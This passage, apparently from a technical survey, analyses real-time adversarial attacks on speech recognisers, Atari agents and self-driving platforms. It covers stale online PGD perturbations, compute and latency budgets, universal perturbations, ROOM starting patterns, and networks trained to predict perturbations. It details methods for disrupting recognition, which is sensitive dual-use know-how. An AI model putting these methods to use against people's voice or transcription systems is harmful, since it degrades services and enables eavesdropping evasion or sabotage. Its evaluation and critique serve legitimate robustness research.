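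This is consistent with the formula, because the original perturbation was much larger than it needed to be. A fifth of the effect at ε = 0.05 is what a fresh perturbation would have at ε = 0.01, or about 2.6 on a scale of 0 to 255, and Kurakin and colleagues had already halved an ImageNet classifier's accuracy with FGSM at ε = 2 on the same scale. A stale perturbation can therefore keep most of its success rate when ε is large and lose nearly all of it when ε is small, so a test of staleness should cover several values of ε.

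Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment, counting only images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. When they set the signs of the largest 30% of gradient entries correctly and the rest at random, the classifier mislabelled about 70% of the images. Roughly 65% of the signs were correct, including those of all the entries that mattered most.

The calculation also assumes that the stale perturbation consists of the signs of a single gradient. After ten steps of PGD, some samples are at the bound and others are inside it, so the gain is Σ δᵢgᵢ with whatever values δ has reached. Those values are fitted to the shape of the loss around the old speech. More steps may fit the perturbation more closely to that speech without improving it on the sound that follows.

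On speech there is another effect, which the gradient misses altogether. Recognisers such as DeepSpeech begin by measuring how much energy the audio has at each frequency. If the speech has amplitude X at some frequency, the perturbation has amplitude D, and their phases differ by φ, the energy of the mixture is proportional to

X² + 2XD · cos φ + D².

The middle term is the first-order effect. An attacker can choose φ for a fresh perturbation to raise or lower the energy as needed, but for a stale one φ is more or less random, and the term averages out to zero. The D² term doesn't depend on the phase. When D is a tenth of X, the middle term can reach 0.2X² but D² is only 0.01X², so little of the effect remains after the phase is lost. In a pause, or at a frequency where the speaker's voice is weak, X is close to zero and D² makes up nearly all of the energy.

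A stale perturbation can still put misleading energy into the quiet parts of the speech, even if its signs match no better than chance. This may partly explain why a universal perturbation, which doesn't depend on the speech it is added to, raised the word error rate from about 2% to between 10% and 19% in Xie and colleagues' experiments. White noise at the same SNR changed the error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the attacker has to put the energy at the right frequencies and times.

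### Reused perturbations in Pong

In at least one setting, perturbations computed from earlier inputs work as well as newly computed ones. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, attacked a neural network that plays the Atari game Pong, choosing an action at each frame from a 42 × 42 greyscale image of the screen. They computed FGSM perturbations at ε = 0.001, using a loss that pushes the network away from its top-ranked action.

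*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), an independent study from the same period, perturbed every frame. Kos and Song tried to reduce the computation. When they perturbed only every tenth frame, the attack was weak. When they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it for the nine frames in between, the attack was as effective as when they computed a new one for every frame.

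They also tried perturbing only the frames where the network's estimate of future reward was high. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per game, roughly as many as perturbing every tenth frame, but did far more damage. In Pong, then, an attacker can save effort by skipping unimportant moments or reusing old perturbations, but not by skipping frames without regard to their importance.

The reused perturbations were at most nine frames old. That is 0.15 seconds if the network receives all of the game's 60 frames per second, or 0.6 seconds if it receives every fourth frame, as is common for Atari agents. The second figure would be close to the delays in online PGD. Kos and Song's attacker had one advantage over a live speech attacker, because each new perturbation started on the frame it was computed for.

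The result could mean that the gradient changes slowly from frame to frame, or that a good perturbation for one Pong frame works on almost all of them, in which case its age hardly matters. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) supports the second explanation. They computed a single perturbation in advance, added it to every frame, and reduced the scores of agents in three Atari games, including Pong, by up to 100%. The bound in some of these attacks was as low as 0.01, but that is still ten times Kos and Song's, so this evidence doesn't rule out the first explanation.

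Tekgul and colleagues also describe an earlier attack, the closest equivalent in games to online PGD. It averages the gradients over the first few states of a game, takes the sign of the average, and adds the resulting perturbation to every later state of that game. They note that its success varies from game to game and that the attacker has to freeze the game while computing the perturbation. Averaging over several states favours directions that work on all of them. An online speech attacker could likewise average gradients over several recent windows before each step, though this would take more computation.

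### Why speech is less forgiving

None of these experiments tested why old perturbations still work in Pong, so the explanation below is an inference from how the inputs and models work.

A pixel in Pong always shows the same place on the screen. The background is fixed and the paddles and ball cover only a few pixels, so two frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly the same input, and their gradients probably have mostly the same signs. In speech, the 500th sample of one window is unrelated to the 500th sample of the next, because the second comes later in the recording and the waveform swings between positive and negative hundreds of times a second.

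Suppose the gradient has a component at the pitch of the speaker's voice, say 200 Hz. If a perturbation at frequency f arrives s seconds out of step, its first-order effect is multiplied by cos(2πfs). At 200 Hz, a shift of 1.25 milliseconds removes the effect and a shift of 2.5 milliseconds reverses it. In the schedule above, each sample lands a full second after the sound it belongs to, which is 200 cycles at this pitch. A pitch difference of one part in 800 therefore puts the perturbation a quarter of a cycle out, and people's pitch varies far more than that within a sentence. The signs of the perturbation and the gradient should then agree about half the time, leaving almost none of the first-order effect.

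The models' outputs differ too. Kos and Song's network has six actions, but these amount to moving up, moving down or staying put. The preferred action may stay the same for many frames, and so may the direction of the perturbation that leads away from it. A speech recogniser has to output a new character every few frames, and a perturbation that hides the "n" in "nobody" may not hide the "u" in "understands". A few wrong moves can also lose a point in Pong, while a misrecognised word usually leaves most of the sentence intact.

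Chiquier and colleagues' trained attack offers indirect evidence that speech perturbations are specific to their targets. When they applied perturbations made for one speaker to another's speech, the word error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%. But a change of speaker is a bigger mismatch than a one-second delay, and their network, unlike PGD, was trained to produce perturbations for future speech.

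An evaluator can check this for online PGD. With the full recording and the model's weights, the evaluator can compute the gradient for the speech on which a perturbation landed in one forward and one backward pass, count how many signs agree, and calculate Σ δᵢgᵢ. It also helps to plot the loss on the later speech against the number of PGD steps, next to the loss on the window. If the loss on the window keeps rising while the loss on the later speech stays flat, running PGD for longer won't improve the attack.

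## Measuring cost and delay

A live attacker has little time to run PGD. Passes through the model take up nearly all of PGD's running time, and an evaluator can count them before running anything.

### Counting passes

Each step of PGD takes one forward and one backward pass, so T steps take T of each. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) gives this count and notes that adversarial training compounds the computation, because every training step has to generate new perturbations. Restarts also multiply the number of passes. Durgule measured robust accuracy with 20 steps and three restarts, which takes 60 forward and 60 backward passes per image, plus three forward passes to score the final perturbations. Averaging each gradient over 25 random draws, as an attack on a randomised model might, would raise each 60 to 1,500.

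For most layers, a full backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, half for the gradient with respect to the layer's input and half for the gradient with respect to its weights. An attack needs only the input gradients, so a step, including its forward pass, should take about as long as two forward passes. If the code also computes the weight gradients, an easy oversight, a step takes about as long as three.

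Online PGD processes more audio per step than offline PGD, by a factor of the window length divided by the piece length. With two-second windows and half-second pieces, each second of speech needs two runs on two seconds of audio each. The recogniser then processes four seconds of audio per second of speech at each step, compared with one for offline PGD. Shortening the pieces to 0.1 seconds raises the factor to 20. Each run also needs a forward pass to transcribe the window.

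The number of steps is a poor basis for comparing different attacks, because some use more passes per step. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of image attacks and allowed each one a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps of plain PGD. Some implementations compute the gradients of two logits separately, so each step takes two backward passes.

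Restarts can also use up the allowed passes. One library's version of APGD starts from five random points by default, instead of the original's one. Under an ℓ1 bound, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the original scored 90.9% on a measure of how close an attack comes to the best known perturbations. The library's version scored about 26% because it ran out of passes before trying smaller perturbations.

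Attacks that use the same number of passes can take different amounts of time. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues ran PGD from one library and Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attack, a nearly identical algorithm, from another. Both used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but on the same type of GPU the first took 282 seconds and the second took 692. Pass counts are better for comparing algorithms, but checking whether an implementation is fast enough to run live requires timing it.

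### Throughput and delay

Throughput is the amount of speech an attack can process per second of computing. If it is too low, the attack falls further behind the speaker over time. Even if the attack keeps up, too long a delay makes each perturbation out of date.

Adding machines can raise the throughput of online PGD, because each machine can work on a different window. It reduces delay much less, because each step starts from the perturbation produced by the previous step, so the steps have to run one after another.

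In *DarkStream*, Quamer and Gutierrez-Osuna (2025) report both speed and delay for a system that disguises a speaker's voice during a call, which has the same timing problem as an online attack. On a GPU, the system processes audio about 200 times faster than real time, but its delay is 84 milliseconds even without waiting for later speech. The version they chose waits for 140 milliseconds of later speech, which makes the words clearer but raises the delay to 203 milliseconds. They measured speed on audio processed all at once and delay on 60-millisecond chunks, so neither figure can be used to estimate the other.

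The same distinction limits what a very fast attack can do. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, use a neural audio codec, a network that converts sound into a compact code and back. A second network alters the code in one forward pass, which takes 3.5 to 6.7 milliseconds per clip, depending on the task. The researchers describe the attack as well suited to real-time streaming systems.

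The attack takes a complete clip as input. In the test on spoken commands, each clip lasted one second, so the altered version of the first sound can't be ready until about 1,007 milliseconds after that sound began. The attack also produces a new waveform that must replace the original, so an attacker could use it on a phone line with a one-second buffer but not through a loudspeaker in a room. Processing shorter chunks might reduce the wait, though perhaps it would also weaken the attack.

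Xie and colleagues report a speed of roughly five times real time for their attack, which uses a language model to predict the next words. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, it takes 663 milliseconds on average to produce three seconds of perturbation:

| Part of the attack | Average time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the speech so far | 5.9 ms | 5.2–7.0 ms |
| Predicting the next words | 654 ms | 562–725 ms |
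| Generating the perturbation | 3.3 ms | 2.6–4.1 ms |
| Total | 663 ms | 564–729 ms |

The language model takes about 99% of the computation time. The attack has ample throughput, but its highest word error rate, 35.6%, comes from a test with no delay. Of the three delays Xie and colleagues tested (0, 0.5 and 1 second), only the longest leaves enough time for the computation, and recording and playback would have to fit in the remaining 271 milliseconds or more. At that delay, the word error rate was between 11.3% and 19.0%, depending on how long the attacker had listened. Xie and colleagues point out that a smaller language model or faster serving software would shorten the delay without changing the rest of the attack.

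### One step in half a second

Chiquier and colleagues timed PGD at 3.13 seconds for a two-second input and their own trained network at 0.014 seconds, both averaged over 200 runs. PGD took about 224 times as long. Elsewhere they report that the network takes on the order of 0.05 seconds on commodity hardware, which would reduce the ratio to about 63.

On the half-second schedule, PGD takes 3.13 seconds to compute each half-second of perturbation, so a single GPU would need more than six minutes to process one minute of speech. Seven GPUs taking turns could keep up, but each perturbation would still arrive at least 3.13 seconds after its window closed. In a four-second sentence, the first window closes at two seconds, so the first perturbation would arrive more than a second after the speaker had finished.

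Ten steps take 3.13 seconds, or about 0.31 seconds each, so only one fits into a delay of 0.5 seconds. An online PGD that met this deadline would therefore be a one-step attack. It would also need a larger step, because a step of 20% of the bound would leave the perturbation at a fifth of its permitted size. The natural choice is one step the size of the full bound, which is FGSM on past speech. Chiquier and colleagues ran their online PGD in the same manner as their offline version, without having to meet this deadline.

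Even one step barely fits in the time available. If the forward pass that transcribes the window takes a third to a half as long as a step, the two together take 0.42 to 0.47 seconds, which leaves 30 to 80 milliseconds for recording the speech and playing the perturbation.

Dividing the total by ten assumes that a run has no fixed overhead, such as the time to move data to the GPU, and this overhead can be large. On one-second commands, Bhattacharya and colleagues report 0.95 seconds for FGSM and 2.49 seconds for ten-step PGD, although we would expect a tenfold difference from the number of passes alone. A fixed overhead would make each of Chiquier and colleagues' steps shorter than 0.31 seconds, but two steps plus the overhead would still take more than half a second. If the overhead were above about 0.2 seconds, even one step wouldn't fit in half a second. The attacker could gain time only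 by doing the setup before the window closes.

The attack on the recogniser with a denoiser is slower still. It takes 30 steps, or 9.4 seconds at the same speed, not counting the time for the denoiser. According to a note in the paper, PGD on the denoiser takes twice as long. That is too short to be the total for 30 steps, but it makes sense as the time per step, which would make the whole run about 19 seconds.

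### PGD on newer hardware

Chiquier and colleagues trained their network on Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, from 2018, but don't name the hardware on which they timed PGD. Newer measurements exist for other targets. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that plans a robot's movements from camera images, using 100 steps of PGD and then 20 steps restricted to whole-number pixel values. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* is iterative but differs from plain PGD because it works on speech features and uses a vocoder, a network that turns features into sound.

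| Attack and target | GPU | Steps | Total time | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiquier and colleagues, DeepSpeech, 2 s of speech | Not stated | 10 | 3.13 s | 0.31 s |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, command classifier, 1 s clips | RTX 5000 Ada or A10 | 10 | 2.49 s | 0.25 s |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, scene classifier, 10 s clips | RTX 5000 Ada or A10 | 10 | 6.55 s | 0.66 s |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, speaker recogniser | RTX 5000 Ada or A10 | 10 | 1.98 s | 0.20 s |
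| *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, speech recognisers | L20 | 50 | About 10 s | 0.20 s |
| Bhosikar and colleagues, small image network | One GPU, model not stated | 120 | About 0.5 s | 0.004 s |

The times per step are the totals divided by the number of steps. On audio, they are of the same order of magnitude as in 2021, despite the newer GPUs. The targets and clip lengths differ too much to isolate the effect of the hardware, and the implementations may also be slow.

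Forward-pass timings from Xie and colleagues suggest that PGD can run much faster. They tested Wav2Vec 2.0, a large recogniser that processes all parts of a clip in parallel. On an A100, each pass took about 6 milliseconds whether the clip lasted one second or four. If each PGD step takes as long as two to three forward passes, ten steps would take 0.12 to 0.18 seconds, well under half a second. This is an estimate, not a measured PGD timing. DeepSpeech would probably gain less from a newer GPU, because its recurrent layers have to process the frames in order.

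The one-step limit is therefore specific to one recogniser, one implementation and one unnamed machine. Anyone who repeats the comparison should time PGD again, since the full ten steps may now meet the deadline. Even then, the perturbation would be out of date by at least the length of the delay when it played.

Large batches can make PGD look faster than it would be in live use. Bhosikar and colleagues needed about 0.5 seconds to attack one image on its own, but only about 0.06 seconds per image when they attacked many at once. An evaluator with stored recordings can save time this way, but a live attacker following one speaker would have to wait for several windows to fill a batch, which would add to the delay. The attacker could instead use the spare capacity to try several random starts on the same window, which would improve the search without adding much time.

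### When speed is not the obstacle

An attacker can keep up with Atari games much more easily. At 60 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds. Tekgul and colleagues subtracted each game-playing agent's response time, which left an attacker 15.7 to 16.3 milliseconds in Pong. Computing an FGSM perturbation took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds, depending on the agent, and averaged about 1.8. Adding a universal perturbation took 0.027 milliseconds.

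Both attacks are fast enough to run between two frames, and by these figures even seven to twelve steps of PGD would fit. Tekgul and colleagues nevertheless consider FGSM unrealistic here because of the agent's memory. The agent chooses its action from a stack of four frames, and FGSM needs the full stack before it can compute a perturbation for all four. By then the agent has already stored the first three, so the attacker would have to change them in memory. Tekgul and colleagues rule this out, arguing that an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory doesn't need adversarial perturbations.

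A universal perturbation avoids the problem because the attacker computes it before the game starts and can add it to each frame as it arrives. The attacker could also avoid the problem by leaving the three stored frames unchanged and running PGD only on the newest one. That attack would be weaker than one on all four frames, but it would be a fairer test of what a fast gradient attack can do.

The attack that averages gradients over a game's first states exceeds the time limit. It took 5.3 to 7.2 seconds in Pong, so without freezing the game, the attacker would have to let an average of 102 states pass before using the perturbation. The only problem is this delay, since the attack computes one perturbation per game and its throughput is therefore sufficient.

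A slow attack can also delay the system it targets. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran attacks on small robotic cars, inside the software that connects the camera to the steering. The camera delivers 30 frames per second, so the steering network has 33 milliseconds per frame. The whole path from camera to motors must take at most 100 milliseconds. Because PGD ran inside this loop, the steering network could not process a frame until PGD had finished its steps. Processing time rose and the frame rate dropped, whereas FGSM left the frame rate roughly unchanged.

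The cars also steered badly under PGD, but late commands can destabilise a vehicle even when they are correct. An evaluator can run the same car with the same lag and no perturbation to find out how much of the effect comes from the perturbation. The lag also makes the attack easier to detect. Nguyen and colleagues propose using changes in steering, processing time and frame rate together to identify the type of attack.

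### Counting the training

A trained attack does most of its computing before anyone speaks. Chiquier and colleagues trained their network on eight GPUs for about two days, which is 8 × 48 = 384 GPU-hours. At 3.13 seconds per window, the same amount of computing would cover

384 × 3,600 / 3.13 ≈ 440,000 windows

of PGD. With two windows per second, that is about 61 hours of speech.

This calculation assumes that PGD and training ran on equal hardware, that training kept all eight GPUs busy, and that one run of PGD occupied a whole GPU. Batching could change the result considerably. If it cut PGD's GPU time per window by a factor of eight, as it did for Bhosikar and colleagues' images, the break-even point would be about 490 hours of speech.

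PGD takes less compute than training a network when an evaluator wants to test one recogniser on a few hours of recordings. With long use, the trained network takes less compute overall, provided the target stays the same. Chiquier and colleagues retrained theirs for the denoiser and again for the adversarially trained recogniser. If each training run took two days, training all three networks took 1,152 GPU-hours. PGD can start on a new model as soon as the attacker has its weights.

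Xie and colleagues needed far less, about 15.5 GPU-hours for each network that uses the language model. They trained 12 of these networks, one for each combination of listening time and delay, in 186 GPU-hours. All their experiments took about 500 GPU-hours. Both teams trained for four passes through the same 100 hours of speech, but the GPU-hours per network differ by a factor of about 25. The GPUs, recognisers and attack networks were all different, so this factor doesn't measure the efficiency of either method.

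A universal perturbation also takes time to train, even though applying it takes almost no computing. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports training times of 23 to 31 hours on one A100 for each fixed piece of audio that manipulates a language model with speech input. Tekgul and colleagues' universal perturbations for Pong took between 5 seconds and just over 2 minutes.

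### What a timing report should state

A single running time such as "3.13 seconds" can't show whether an attack would work live. A useful report gives at least the following:

- The GPU and software that ran the attack, and whether the target model shared the same machine.
- The length of the input and the length of the perturbation that each run produces.
- The batch size, which should be one for a live attack on a single speaker.
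- The number of steps, restarts and passes per step, including any pass that transcribes the window.
- The time for recording and playback, separately from computing. Chiquier and colleagues tried total delays of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 second to allow for both, but give no breakdown.
- The slowest runs as well as the average. With a deadline of 700 milliseconds, Xie and colleagues' attack would pass on its average of 663 and still miss the deadline in some settings.
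- What the timer covers. GPU software often returns control to the program before the GPU has finished, so a timer that doesn't wait for the result can report far too short a time. The first few runs are often slower because of one-off setup, and the report should say whether the average includes them.

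## Other attacks that can run live

In online PGD, the attacker does all the computation after hearing the speech. In other live attacks, the attacker does most or all of it before anyone speaks, by preparing a fixed perturbation, a starting point for PGD, or a trained network.

### One perturbation for every recording

A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every input. To find it, the attacker solves

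maximise E[ L(f(x + δ), y) ] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where E is the average over a collection of recordings x with transcripts y. Offline PGD solves the same problem for one recording, and the algorithm hardly changes. At each step the attacker averages the gradients from a batch of recordings, moves δ uphill and projects it back. Xie and colleagues made a three-second universal perturbation this way, as a comparison for their own attack. They made ten passes through about 28,500 recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks.

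The live part of the attack is just playback, so the perturbation can cover the first word.

In exchange, the attacker can't tailor the perturbation to the recording. Suppose the loss is linear and g is the gradient for one recording. The best universal perturbation uses the signs of the average gradient and raises the loss by ε‖E[g]‖₁ on average, while a separate perturbation for each recording would raise it by ε · E‖g‖₁. If the gradient for one audio sample is +1 in 60% of recordings and −1 in the rest, the average is 0.2, so the universal perturbation gets a fifth of the possible gain from that sample. In speech the signs probably agree even less often, so a universal perturbation, like a stale one, must work mainly by adding misleading energy.

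A fixed pattern is also easier to remove. Chiquier and colleagues point out that an eavesdropper who knows a universal perturbation can subtract it.

### Universal perturbations without access to the target

Two systems from 2025 use universal perturbations against models that the attacker can't inspect. Both change the speaker's audio before anyone else receives it, so they suit calls and uploads but can't hide a conversation from a microphone in the same room.

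Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, describe AudioShield, which protects callers from automatic transcription. An encoder network turns the speech into a compact code, AudioShield adds the perturbation to the code, and a decoder turns the result back into speech. The core of the objective is

minimise E[ L(f(dec(enc(x) + δ)), t) ] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ τ,

where t is a fixed phrase such as "open the door". An extra term in the loss pulls δ towards the code for a recording of that phrase, which helps the perturbation transfer to other recognisers. The update is a PGD step, with the sign of the gradient and clipping to ±τ, so PGD still does the work, but before the call.

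Jin and colleagues computed the perturbation on DeepSpeech 2 with 500 recordings and tested it on 2,000 others. They counted an attack as successful if the character error rate reached 50%, regardless of the transcript's content. The success rate was 78% to 91% on commercial recognisers from Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba. The average was 82%, compared with 38% to 54% for three earlier universal perturbations that add noise to the waveform.

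Those figures are for "open the door", which was one of the better phrases for AudioShield. On iFlytek's recogniser, it scored 80.1% with that phrase but averaged 70.6% over ten phrases. One of the earlier attacks, which is untargeted and so doesn't depend on a phrase, scored 74.6% on the same recogniser. AudioShield's clearer advantage is in sound quality. A network that rates speech from 1 to 5 gave its output 2.45, compared with 1.33 to 1.71 for the earlier attacks and 3.99 for clean speech.

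AudioShield has to run the encoder and decoder during the call, which delayed the speech by 409 milliseconds in a live test, compared with about 6 milliseconds for adding noise. In that test, AudioShield succeeded on eight or nine of ten recordings with each commercial recogniser. Anyone repeating the experiment should also send speech through the encoder and decoder with δ set to zero, because rebuilding the speech may itself cause some transcription errors.

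*Enkidu* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) protects recordings from voice cloning, in which software imitates a person from a sample of their speech. Its perturbation is a patch of 120 spectrogram frames, computed separately for each user and repeated for the length of the recording. The method has no access to the cloning software, so it computes the patch on a speaker recogniser, to change how the recogniser represents the user's voice. The printed objective needs a minus sign, because it minimises the distance between the original and altered representations, which would preserve the voice. To protect a new recording, the user's device converts it to a spectrogram, adds the patch and converts it back.

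The test covered six cloning systems and five speaker recognisers, but only one speaker. Of 100 recordings, 70 were used to compute the patch. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/29, which suggests that 29 recordings were used for testing. On average, about 69% of the clones failed to match the speaker's real voice, which is the result that matters for impersonation. An average of about 82% failed to match the protected recording. The paper's text gives this second average as 87.67%, but its table doesn't support that figure.

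Whisper transcribed the protected recordings without error. A perturbation can therefore disguise a voice and leave the words fully transcribable, so one that works against cloning may not work against transcription.

### Starting PGD from a prepared pattern

PGD usually starts from zero or a random point, and spends its first steps getting from there to a useful perturbation. Guesmi and colleagues prepare a better starting point in advance. Their method, ROOM, works on images and has an offline and an online part:

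1. Choose a true class and a wrong target class. Run an ordinary targeted attack on a set of images from the true class.
2. Compute the correlation between every pair of the resulting perturbations, and keep the one that correlates best with all the others.
3. When a new image from that class arrives, start PGD from the stored pattern.
4. Before each step, check the clock, and stop when the time limit is reached.

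The method works because perturbations that push images from one particular class to another resemble each other. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the pattern chosen. On MNIST digits at ε = 0.2, accuracy fell below 20% with the best-correlated pattern but stayed as high as 90% with the worst-correlated one.

The attacker needs a pattern for every ordered pair of classes, or 90 patterns for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. The attacker also has to know the class of the new image, which takes one extra forward pass if nobody provides it.

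ROOM helps most when there is time for only a few steps. The table shows the classifier's remaining accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Images and number of steps | Start from zero | Random start | ROOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 steps | 99.5% | 97.1% | 76.3% |
| MNIST, 10 steps | 84.9% | 47% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 step | 71.7% | 62.1% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | 40.9% | 32.3% | 26.5% |
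| CIFAR-10, 4 steps | 9.6% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet, 1 step | 75% | 71.9% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet, 5 steps | 15.6% | 12.5% | 8.4% |

After 20 steps, all three starting points left no accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

Part of ROOM's lead comes from the small step size. On MNIST, ten steps from zero total just over the bound, and two steps reach about a fifth of it. The stored pattern comes from a finished attack, so it is already large. A single full-size step, as in FGSM, would be a fairer comparison when time is short. But the random starts are also larger than zero, and ROOM beat those too, so the pattern evidently contains useful information.

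Guesmi and colleagues also report how many images per second each attack can handle while still reaching a given success rate. They count any wrong label as a success, even though the attack aims at a particular class. At a 60% success rate, ROOM could handle 200 CIFAR-10 images per second and ordinary PGD could handle 1.4. On ImageNet, ROOM could handle 16 and PGD 0.625. These are speed-ups of about 140 times on CIFAR-10 and 26 times on ImageNet, but they report "up to 90 times" in the abstract and up to 12 times on average for PGD in the discussion.

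The speed-up on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the accuracy table. Starting from zero, PGD reached 59% success in two steps. ROOM reached 51% in one step and 73% in two, so it saved less than one of PGD's two steps. If both results are right, the timed runs must have used very different settings. The step counts are the more reliable measure of how much a good starting point helps.

On MNIST, ROOM fooled the classifier on every image at 1,250 images per second, or 0.8 milliseconds per image. Ordinary PGD had no effect at that speed. If PGD couldn't make useful progress in that time, the stored pattern must have produced nearly all of ROOM's effect, and the attack was essentially a universal perturbation for one pair of classes.

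The printed algorithm contains errors that would affect anyone reimplementing it. It sets the adversarial image equal to the pattern instead of adding the pattern to the image. It also moves the full ε from the original image at every step, so it never uses the step size.

Guesmi and colleagues leave audio for future work. The natural version for speech would start each run of online PGD from a universal perturbation. This could help an attacker who has time for only one or two steps. Even if PGD made no progress, the attacker could still play the universal perturbation.

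### Imitating an offline attack

A neural network can replace the live search altogether. Gong and colleagues train one to copy the decisions of a slow offline attack, which they call the expert, in three phases:

1. **Demonstrations.** The expert attacks each training recording with full knowledge of it. For every moment t, the attacker stores the sound up to t together with what the expert's perturbation does at t + d + 1, where d is the delay.
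2. **Training.** A recurrent network, which processes a sequence piece by piece and keeps a running summary, receives the sound up to t and predicts the expert's action. Training reduces the difference between the two.
3. **Attack.** The trained network receives live sound and the attacker plays what it predicts.

Gong and colleagues first describe the problem as reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its actions by trial and reward. The reward comes only at the end, when the target model produces its output, so it is hard to tell which of many earlier actions helped. An expert to copy gives the network a correct answer for every moment.

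Their test on one-second voice commands used five bursts of noise, each lasting 0.01 seconds. All the samples in a burst had the same fixed value, so the attack only had to choose five starting times. The bursts covered 800 of the 16,000 samples. The attack limits how many samples change rather than how much each one changes, and the noise is audible.

The expert used differential evolution rather than PGD. Differential evolution is a search that keeps a set of candidate solutions and combines them to make new ones. It ran for 75 rounds with ten candidates, looking for the times that most reduced the model's confidence in its original answer. Gong and colleagues chose it because it needs only the model's outputs and can handle unusual constraints. They also argue that the target's feature extraction makes gradients hard to compute, but Carlini and Wagner had already differentiated through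 a similar stage in DeepSpeech.

The trained network updates its five predicted times every 0.01 seconds and emits a burst as soon as a predicted time arrives. Its highest success rate was 43.5%, compared with 90.5% for the best expert, both with bursts at full amplitude (the largest value a sample can take). At most other amplitudes, the network succeeded 30% to 50% as often as the expert. Its highest success rate was only slightly lower, at 42.2%, on recordings that neither it nor the target model had trained on.

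The gap between 43.5% and 90.5% arises both because the attack runs live and because the network copies the expert imperfectly. Most of it probably comes from the imperfect copying, as the timing errors reported earlier suggest. The expert's search is random, so it can give different answers for the same recording, and the network cannot predict which one.

Replacing the expert with PGD might not solve this, because PGD from different random starts also ends at very different perturbations with nearly the same loss. If one good perturbation sets a sample to +ε and another sets it to −ε, a network that minimises its squared error against both will output something near zero, which is worse than either. An attacker can avoid the problem by always starting PGD from zero, or by training the network on the damage it does instead of its similarity to an expert.

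### Forecasting the perturbation instead of the speech

Chiquier and colleagues train their network on damage. It works on the schedule already described for online PGD, with two seconds of speech in and half a second of perturbation out, after a half-second delay. This is a predictive attack, because a single forward pass maps past sound to a perturbation for sound that doesn't exist yet. The training objective is

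maximise E[ L(f(x + δ), y) ] over θ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the weights of the attack network A, and each half-second piece of δ is A(w; θ), with w the two-second window that ended half a second before the piece begins. The recogniser f stays fixed.

One training step goes like this:

1. Slide the window along a recording and compute a piece of perturbation for each position.
2. Add all the pieces to the recording at the times when they would play.
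3. Run the recogniser on the whole result and compute the CTC loss against the full transcript.
4. Back-propagate through the recogniser and the perturbation to the weights of the attack network, and change them to raise the loss.

The loss covers the whole recording because, without timestamps in the transcripts, there is no way to score a half-second piece separately.

The main difference from online PGD is that the attack network's training loss is computed on the speech its perturbation is added to. That speech is available in training because the recordings are complete, and the network no longer needs it during a live attack.

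The network receives the two seconds as a spectrogram with 161 frequencies. Eight convolutional blocks compress it, and four more blocks and a final layer expand the result into 8,000 audio samples. A tanh function keeps every output between −1 and 1, so multiplying by ε keeps the perturbation within the bound without clipping. Chiquier and colleagues also tried predicting a spectrogram, but a predicted spectrogram may not correspond to any real waveform, and predicting the waveform directly worked better.

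Chiquier and colleagues consider it infeasible to predict the coming speech and run an ordinary attack on the prediction, because speech is too uncertain. After "nobody", the speaker might say "understands", "knows" or "came", with different timing and pitch each time. A perturbation made for one of these may do nothing to the others. The attacker only needs a sound that would disrupt most of the likely words, and Chiquier and colleagues describe the network as learning to "hedge the bet".

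When the loss is linear, the best perturbation given the past sound is ε times the sign of E[g | past], the average gradient over everything the speaker might say next. In the earlier example, an audio sample's gradient is +1 in 60% of recordings. Suppose half the recordings have an opening after which the gradient is +1 in 90% of cases, and the other half have an opening after which it is +1 in 30%. The average gradients are then 0.8 and −0.4. An attacker who knows how the recording began can match the sign each time and gains (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6 on average.

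| Attack | Follows the sign of | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | E[g] | 20% |
| Ideal predictive attack | E[g given the past] | 60% |
| Offline attack | g | 100% |

The order is the same for any linear loss, although two of the attacks can tie. In this example, no perturbation based on past sound alone can achieve more than 60% on average, including online PGD and any attack on a single predicted continuation. But a trained network only approximates the ideal, and it could do worse than online PGD if it was trained badly or on unsuitable speech.

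By the same reasoning, an attacker with a fast enough speech generator could improve online PGD by producing several possible continuations, averaging their gradients and running PGD on the average. This would estimate E[g | past] directly, without training an attack network, but it would require many more passes through the recogniser.

Chiquier and colleagues tested their network mainly by adding its output digitally to LibriSpeech recordings and transcribing them with DeepSpeech, the recogniser they had trained it against. Long words were easier to disrupt than short ones. The attack disrupted "remembered" most and hardly affected "held" and "often". Very common words such as "the" and "they" were among the hardest to disrupt. People who transcribed the attacked recordings made only 4% more errors than on clean ones.

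When they trained a network for no delay and then played its output later, the word error rate fell by more than the shorter coverage could explain, so the network had evidently fitted its output to particular moments in the upcoming speech.

They also played the perturbation through loudspeakers in two real locations, but give only a few example transcripts. The network always receives clean speech in training, so the digital tests don't measure how much the attack weakens when the microphone also picks up the perturbation.

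### A predictive attack on voice cloning

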